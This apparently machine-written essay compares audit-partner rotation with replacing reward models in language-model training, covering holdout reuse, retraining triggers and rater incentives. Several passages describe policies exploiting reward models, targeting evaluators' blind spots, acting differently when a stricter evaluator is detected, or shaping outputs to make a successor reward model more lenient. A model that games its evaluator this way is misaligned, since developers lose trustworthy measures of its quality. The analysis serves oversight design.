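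Goel and colleagues found a similar problem when they had nine language models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though on a multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen without favouritism, because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it.

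### How a held-out evaluator loses its independence

Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers may submit 100 answer sheets and see the total score for each. She fills in every sheet at random, so each scores close to 50%. She then reverses all the answers on the sheets that scored below half and combines the 100 sheets by majority vote. The combined sheet will score about 65% on this test but only 50% on a new one, because she has used the scores to get information about these 400 answers without learning anything about the subject.

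A developer does a milder version of this by trying 100 training settings and keeping each change that raises the held-out score. The evaluator supplies no reward, but its scores still shape the policy through the developer's choices. The evaluator loses some independence whenever someone acts on a score, but not from scoring alone.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposed a reusable holdout to limit this loss. An analyst can study the training data freely, but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm that checks whether a finding also holds there. If nearly all the findings hold, the answers reveal very little. Suppose she makes 1,000 checks and five fail. Recording which five takes about 43 bits, whereas 1,000 unpredictable yes-or-no answers would take 1,000 bits. With so little information about the held-out data, she can't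 have fitted her conclusions to it very closely.

The protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the held-out set's size. Ten times as many held-out prompts would therefore allow about a hundred times as many failed checks.

A developer could have a program compare the training and held-out scores at each checkpoint and report only whether the gap has passed a limit set in advance. This would protect the held-out prompts from overuse. It would not correct the judge's mistakes, because a judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too. The developer would need a judge with different errors, or human judges, to correct those.

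Some uses of a held-out score do little damage. Choosing one of 20 independent policies applies about 2 nats of optimisation pressure, by the formula for best-of-n selection, while training can move a policy by hundreds of nats. Using a held-out evaluator to decide when to stop training is usually worthwhile if the developer reports the final quality from another evaluator that wasn't used in that decision.

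### Handing over the files

A new reward model works better with its predecessor's comparisons, just as a new auditor works better with the old auditor's records. In the four-round simulation, keeping all the old comparisons and adding the new ones gave the best results. Deleting the old comparisons so that the new model starts without them would discard evidence without ending any relationship like the one between an auditor and a client.

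The data a developer passes to a new reward model still affects whether it repeats the old one's mistakes. The choices people made are evidence about quality, while the old reward model's scores are estimates of quality that contain its errors. The counselling study used those scores to select examples for the new reward model, which is a bit like asking a new auditor to start from the old auditor's conclusions instead of the invoices.

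## Audit lessons that mislead

Some audit rules depend on what auditors remember, expect or want. A frozen reward model doesn't remember the policy, expect a successor or want to keep its job, so it can be a mistake for developers to copy fixed terms, cooling-off periods, the threat of a successor's scrutiny or penalties for the evaluator.

### Terms measured in years

Regulators measure the limit on an auditor's service in years because they expect sympathy to grow as the auditor and the client's managers work together. An auditor normally completes one audit a year, so years are a reasonable measure of contact, and a regulator can easily check when an auditor started.

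A fixed rotation schedule may even work well as a cautious limit on tenure. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied more than 3,300 clients of six large US audit firms between 2008 and 2014. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term, although their tests could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets. One explanation they offer is that five years is short enough to prevent a decline.

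Unlike auditing, training has no fixed amount of contact per year. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a reward model, stores one for a year, and trains a policy against the other for a day, moving the policy 250 nats. A calendar rule would retire the stored copy and keep the other. But the copies still have identical parameters, so swapping them would change nothing. The day of training changed only the policy, which now produces outputs that both copies overrate.

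Counting a reward model's uses instead of its days in service doesn't solve the problem. If a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers a million times, the chosen answers are still only 1.84 nats from the starting policy, because each selection starts from that same policy. Reinforcement learning carries each change into the next step, so the distance can keep growing.

Time does matter when the right answer changes. A reward model fitted to tax advice in 2025 may prefer advice that a 2026 law has made wrong, even if no model has been trained against it. A yearly review could catch this, but the developer would need new comparisons to correct the reward model.

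### A trigger based on KL divergence

A developer could replace or retrain the reward model once the policy has moved a set distance from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. This is easy to estimate because it requires no human judgements, only a sample of outputs and the probabilities that the current and starting policies give them.

The limit is hard to set. In the four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues, a limit of about 200 nats would have suited the first reward model but been too strict for the fourth.

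KL divergence also measures how much the outputs have changed, whether or not the change is harmful. Suppose each answer has 200 places where the starting policy picks one of two synonyms with equal probability, independently of its other picks. If training makes the policy always pick the first, the divergence is 200 × ln 2, or about 139 nats, and the answers are as good as before. Now suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers contain an invented reference, which the reward model likes. If training leaves only those answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A limit of 100 nats would stop the harmless run and let the harmful one continue.

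The developer must also decide which policy to measure distance from. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same policy from round to round, its distance from the original policy accumulated. If a trigger had used only the distance from the start of the latest round, that distance would have reset to zero each time. The distance from the policies whose outputs the raters compared is more relevant, because the reward model learned from those outputs.

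### A trigger based on disagreement

A developer could instead act when the training reward and a held-out evaluator's score move apart, which is more direct evidence of overfitting.

The average gap between proxy and gold scores can hide errors in individual scores. Suppose the reward model underrates 95 outputs by 0.1 points each and overrates five by 1.9. The errors cancel, so the average gap is zero, but training will favour the five overrated outputs. Wolf and colleagues therefore put both sets of scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions every 300 training steps. At large distances from the starting policy, the distributions moved apart again in every round, even though retraining had narrowed the average gap.

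Comparing distributions can also miss disagreements between evaluators. If one evaluator scores two answers 8 and 4 and another scores them 4 and 8, the distributions are identical, but the evaluators rank the answers in opposite order. The developer should also compare the scores for each output.

Frequent checks make false alarms likely. A run of 6,000 steps with a check every 300 steps has 20 checks. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row before acting would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real problems.

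A developer could use KL divergence to decide when to check the reward model, and its disagreement with human raters to decide whether to retrain it. For example, people might compare a sample of current outputs with the starting policy's after every 20 nats of divergence, or sooner if the held-out score fell. If they found that the reward model was overrating the new outputs, the developer would stop training the policy and retrain the reward model on those comparisons.

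Developers can test whether triggered retraining works better than scheduled retraining. Lennox suggests that regulators introduce firm rotation for only some companies at first, so that the others can serve as a comparison. A developer could train ten copies of a policy under each approach, give both groups the same number of new comparisons, and have people judge the final policies.

### Cooling-off periods and stored reward models

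A cooling-off period is meant to let an audit partner's sympathy for a client fade before the partner returns. The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms lengthened this period for lead partners in the United States from two years to five.

An audit partner's sympathy for a client may outlast a mandatory break. Firth, Rui and Wu (2012), in *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, studied China, where partners had to wait two years before returning to a client. Partners who returned tended to treat their former clients more favourably than the partners in cases where nobody returned, as measured by how often they issued modified opinions, which contain a reservation or warning. Companies were also more likely to get their old partner back if they had faced larger corrections just before the wait ended.

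Some of those companies may have asked for the old partner because the new one was strict. The returning partners may therefore have already been unusually friendly, so the study can't show how much a partner's sympathy for a client fades during an ordinary absence. It still gives regulators a reason to worry about partners returning to former clients.

A stored reward model keeps all its errors. Reusing it can still look sensible if its replacement has different errors, since each model penalises what the other rewards.

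Suppose exploit a raises reward model A's score by 2 points and lowers reward model B's by 0.5, while exploit b raises B's score by 2 and lowers A's by 0.5. Suppose also that these effects are additive and that each exploit makes the answer worse.

| Answer | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exploit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit a | +2 | −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.5 |
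| Exploit b | −0.5 | +2 | +0.75 | −0.5 |
| Both exploits | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

If A and B take equal turns, each exploit gains 0.75 points on average. In a simple model of learning, each training step changes an exploit's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a tenth of what the exploit adds to the score, where p is the share of answers that use it. A ten-step turn under A raises the log-odds of exploit a by 2, and a ten-step turn under B lowers them by 0.5, so each pair of turns raises them by 1.5. An exploit that starts in 1% of answers appears in about 48% after three pairs of turns and 99% after six. Exploit b reaches the same levels, so the policy ends up using both almost all the time.

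B's turns slow the growth of exploit a without stopping it, because B subtracts less than A adds. If B subtracted 3 points instead of 0.5, alternation would work against both exploits. A developer who knows only that the two models have different errors can't tell which case applies.

Scoring each answer with both models and using the lower score blocks either exploit on its own. But it rewards the combination, and whether the policy finds the combination depends on what it already does. Let q be the share of answers that contain exploit b. Adding exploit a costs 0.5 points when b is absent and gains 2 when it is present (from −0.5 to 1.5), so on average it gains:

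2q − 0.5(1 − q) = 2.5q − 0.5

The average gain is positive only if q is above 20%. A fresh policy that uses each exploit in 1% of its answers would therefore lose points by using either more often. But a policy that has already trained against A and uses exploit a in 90% of its answers gains 1.75 points on average by adding exploit b. Under the same model of learning, b becomes common well before a disappears, and the policy then keeps both.

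The developer should therefore treat a returning reward model as untested, have it score the current policy's outputs, and ask people to judge the ones it scores highest. If it overrates them, the developer can retrain it on those judgements. The new comparisons should include answers with each exploit alone as well as both together, since comparing answers that have both exploits with answers that have neither measures only the combined effect. Restarting the policy would also remove the exploits it learned from the first model.

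### Care before a successor arrives

An auditor who expects a successor has a reason to correct mistakes before the successor finds them. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) could test this in China because the finance ministry had required audit firms since 2006 to report listed clients' pre-audit profits. If these differed from the audited profits, the auditor had made the company change its accounts.

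| Year of the audit | Share with a correction to profits |
|---|---|
| Departing partner's last year before mandatory rotation | 77% |
| New partner's first year | 75% |
| Years not affected by mandatory rotation | 66% |

These figures come from ACCA (2018), which also reports that corrections lowered profits nearly twice as often as they raised them. The downward corrections cut reported profits by 16.2% on average.

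A correction occurs only when a company's draft accounts contain an error and the auditor finds it and insists on a change. Lennox and colleagues argue that rotation affects the auditor but gives the company no direct reason to prepare worse accounts. That is plausible, but a manager who knows that a new partner is coming might try to get a doubtful entry approved while the familiar partner is still there, which would raise the number of corrections even if the partner took no extra care.

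Only the final-year result depends on foresight, because the first-year result could come simply from a new person having different habits. The results may also depend on the Chinese setting. Zhang suggests that long relationships there may encourage collusion because personal connections are so important. CUHK Business School notes that close ties between incoming and outgoing auditors raise doubts about how well rotation works in China.

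An audit can also get worse as the auditor's departure approaches, which Lennox calls the "lame duck" effect. The team has less reason to work hard for a client it is about to lose, and the firm may move its best staff to clients it can keep. Gipper and colleagues found that US lead partners' hours jumped in their first year and fell steadily afterwards, but audit quality didn't measurably fall. Companies announced more corrections to previously published accounts in the first two years after a partner change, which may mean that new partners were finding old mistakes. The researchers note that US auditors face strict inspection and a high risk of lawsuits, either of which could discourage carelessness in a partner's final year.

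Expecting a successor to check their work can make auditors more careful, but it can't have this effect on a frozen reward model, which scores outputs the same way whether or not anyone will check its scores.

Under standard training, the prospect of a new reward model doesn't discourage a policy from exploiting the current one. Suppose a trick gains one point from the current reward model but will lose three under the next. Until the replacement, training counts only the gain, so it makes the trick more common. A new auditor can find an old false sale in the records, but a policy's old outputs usually have no further effect on its reward, even if the next reward model would have scored them badly.

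A developer who wants the next reward model to influence current training has to include it in the reward. Gauthier and colleagues proposed a penalty that does something like this by estimating how current outputs would change the next reward model. It is simpler to score outputs with both the current and next reward models, but the policy can then overfit both, and the next one no longer provides an independent check.

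### Policies that reason about their own training

Some policies could be an exception. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and their training text may describe how developers train models like them. Such a model could take a coming change of evaluator into account even though its current reward does not reflect that change. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes policies that target their evaluator's blind spots, which makes this more plausible. But a policy can target blind spots without expecting a new evaluator, so this behavior is weak evidence that announcing a replacement would make a policy behave better.

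The announcement could have that effect only if the policy had information about the successor and tended to let it affect present answers. Even then, the effect might be unwelcome. The policy could stop using a trick only when it detected signs that the stricter evaluator was in use. It could also produce outputs that would make the next reward model more lenient after retraining.

A developer could test whether expecting a new evaluator reduces a policy's exploits by giving the policy the same 500 prompts with one of three notices, chosen at random. The first would say that a different evaluator will recheck the answers next month, the second would say that the present evaluator will stay, and the third would give irrelevant information of similar length. If people found fewer exploits only after the first notice, the expected change of evaluator would probably be the cause.

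The developer should assess the answers as well as the reasoning, because a policy might change its behaviour without writing down why. A judge in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues seems to have done this.

A positive result would apply only to that policy and that kind of notice. The developer would still need to check whether the better behaviour lasted once the policy no longer had any sign of a coming recheck.

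### Fees, liability and disclosure

Audit rules also try to change what the evaluator stands to gain or lose. An auditor may lose fees, face a lawsuit or damage her reputation. Gipper and colleagues found that when a partner left a client early without a known reason such as retirement or promotion, it was more likely that the client had restated its accounts or that inspectors had criticized the audit. The researchers take this as evidence that poor audits can harm a partner's career.

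Requiring auditors to disclose their tenure is a milder measure than requiring rotation. For financial years ending on or after 15 December 2017, US auditors have had to state in their reports the year their continuous service to the company began. *Audit regulation and auditors’ behaviour* (2025) compares companies subject to the rule in 2017 with companies not yet covered. If quality improved by five points in the first group and two in the second, this method would attribute three points to the rule.

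The study finds some evidence that the rule led to more cautious accounts and better audits. It finds no strong evidence of a larger effect among long-serving auditors, and suggests that auditors in general expected closer public scrutiny. The method assumes the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule, which may not hold if companies with different year-ends also differ in other ways.

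If the rule had worked mainly by exposing long relationships, which rotation is meant to prevent, auditors in those relationships would have had the most reason to change. But the change did not clearly differ by length of service, which fits better with the rule having worked through general attention to auditors.

Investors may not see a long relationship between a company and its auditor as a warning. *The Impact of Mandatory Auditor Tenure Disclosures on the Cost of Debt* finds that, after the rule, the yield spread on companies' bonds fell as their auditors' tenure increased. The spread is the extra return investors want for lending to a company instead of holding a safer bond. Lennox reports that bondholders also seemed to value long tenure in an earlier study by Mansi and colleagues (2004). Disclosure could therefore reward the relationships that rotation rules are meant to end.

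These incentives don't affect a frozen reward model. Neither stating when it entered service nor threatening to delete it will change its scores. A language model used as a judge may respond to a threat in its instructions, but it could as easily become more lenient as more careful.

### People whom incentives can still reach

The raters who compare outputs respond to how a developer pays them. Suppose a rater earns $0.50 per comparison. She can do 20 careful comparisons an hour for $10, or skim 60 for $30. Suppose also that 10% of the comparisons have known answers, and that she gets 10% of these wrong when careful and 40% when skimming. She would then make 0.2 known errors an hour when careful and 2.4 when skimming. Skimming earns her $20 more an hour but adds 2.2 known errors, so careful work would pay better if the developer deducted more than about $9.09 per error.

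The developer should dock raters' pay only for errors on comparisons with a clearly correct answer. If raters lose money whenever they disagree with the majority, they have a reason to guess what others will choose, and the reward model will learn any mistake the majority shares. A bonus for accuracy may be easier to defend than a deduction that could cost a rater most of an hour's pay.

Contractors who supply comparisons or reward models want repeat orders. A developer can give them a reason to be strict by basing renewals on how well their work predicts later human judgements of trained policies' outputs. Basing renewals on how high the policy's reward rises would encourage leniency.

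The engineers who train a policy often decide when to stop training and which evaluator's scores to report. If their bonuses depend on a reward score, they have a reason to keep training after quality starts to fall, or to choose a lenient evaluator. A manager could instead have a separate team choose the final evaluator before training begins, and reward engineers for reporting exploits even when that delays a release.

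Developers could also disclose how far the policy moved while training against the reward model, how many reward models they tried, and whether the evaluator behind the published result had influenced training. These details would be much more useful to readers than the date on which a reward model entered service. Readers could then question the managers who approved the release, and those managers have reputations to protect.

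Outside evaluators, whom a developer pays to assess finished models, are in much the same position as auditors. They may hope for another contract and get to know the developer's staff over several years. A fixed term in years could be reasonable for them, though it carries the same risk that a successor will know less about the systems.
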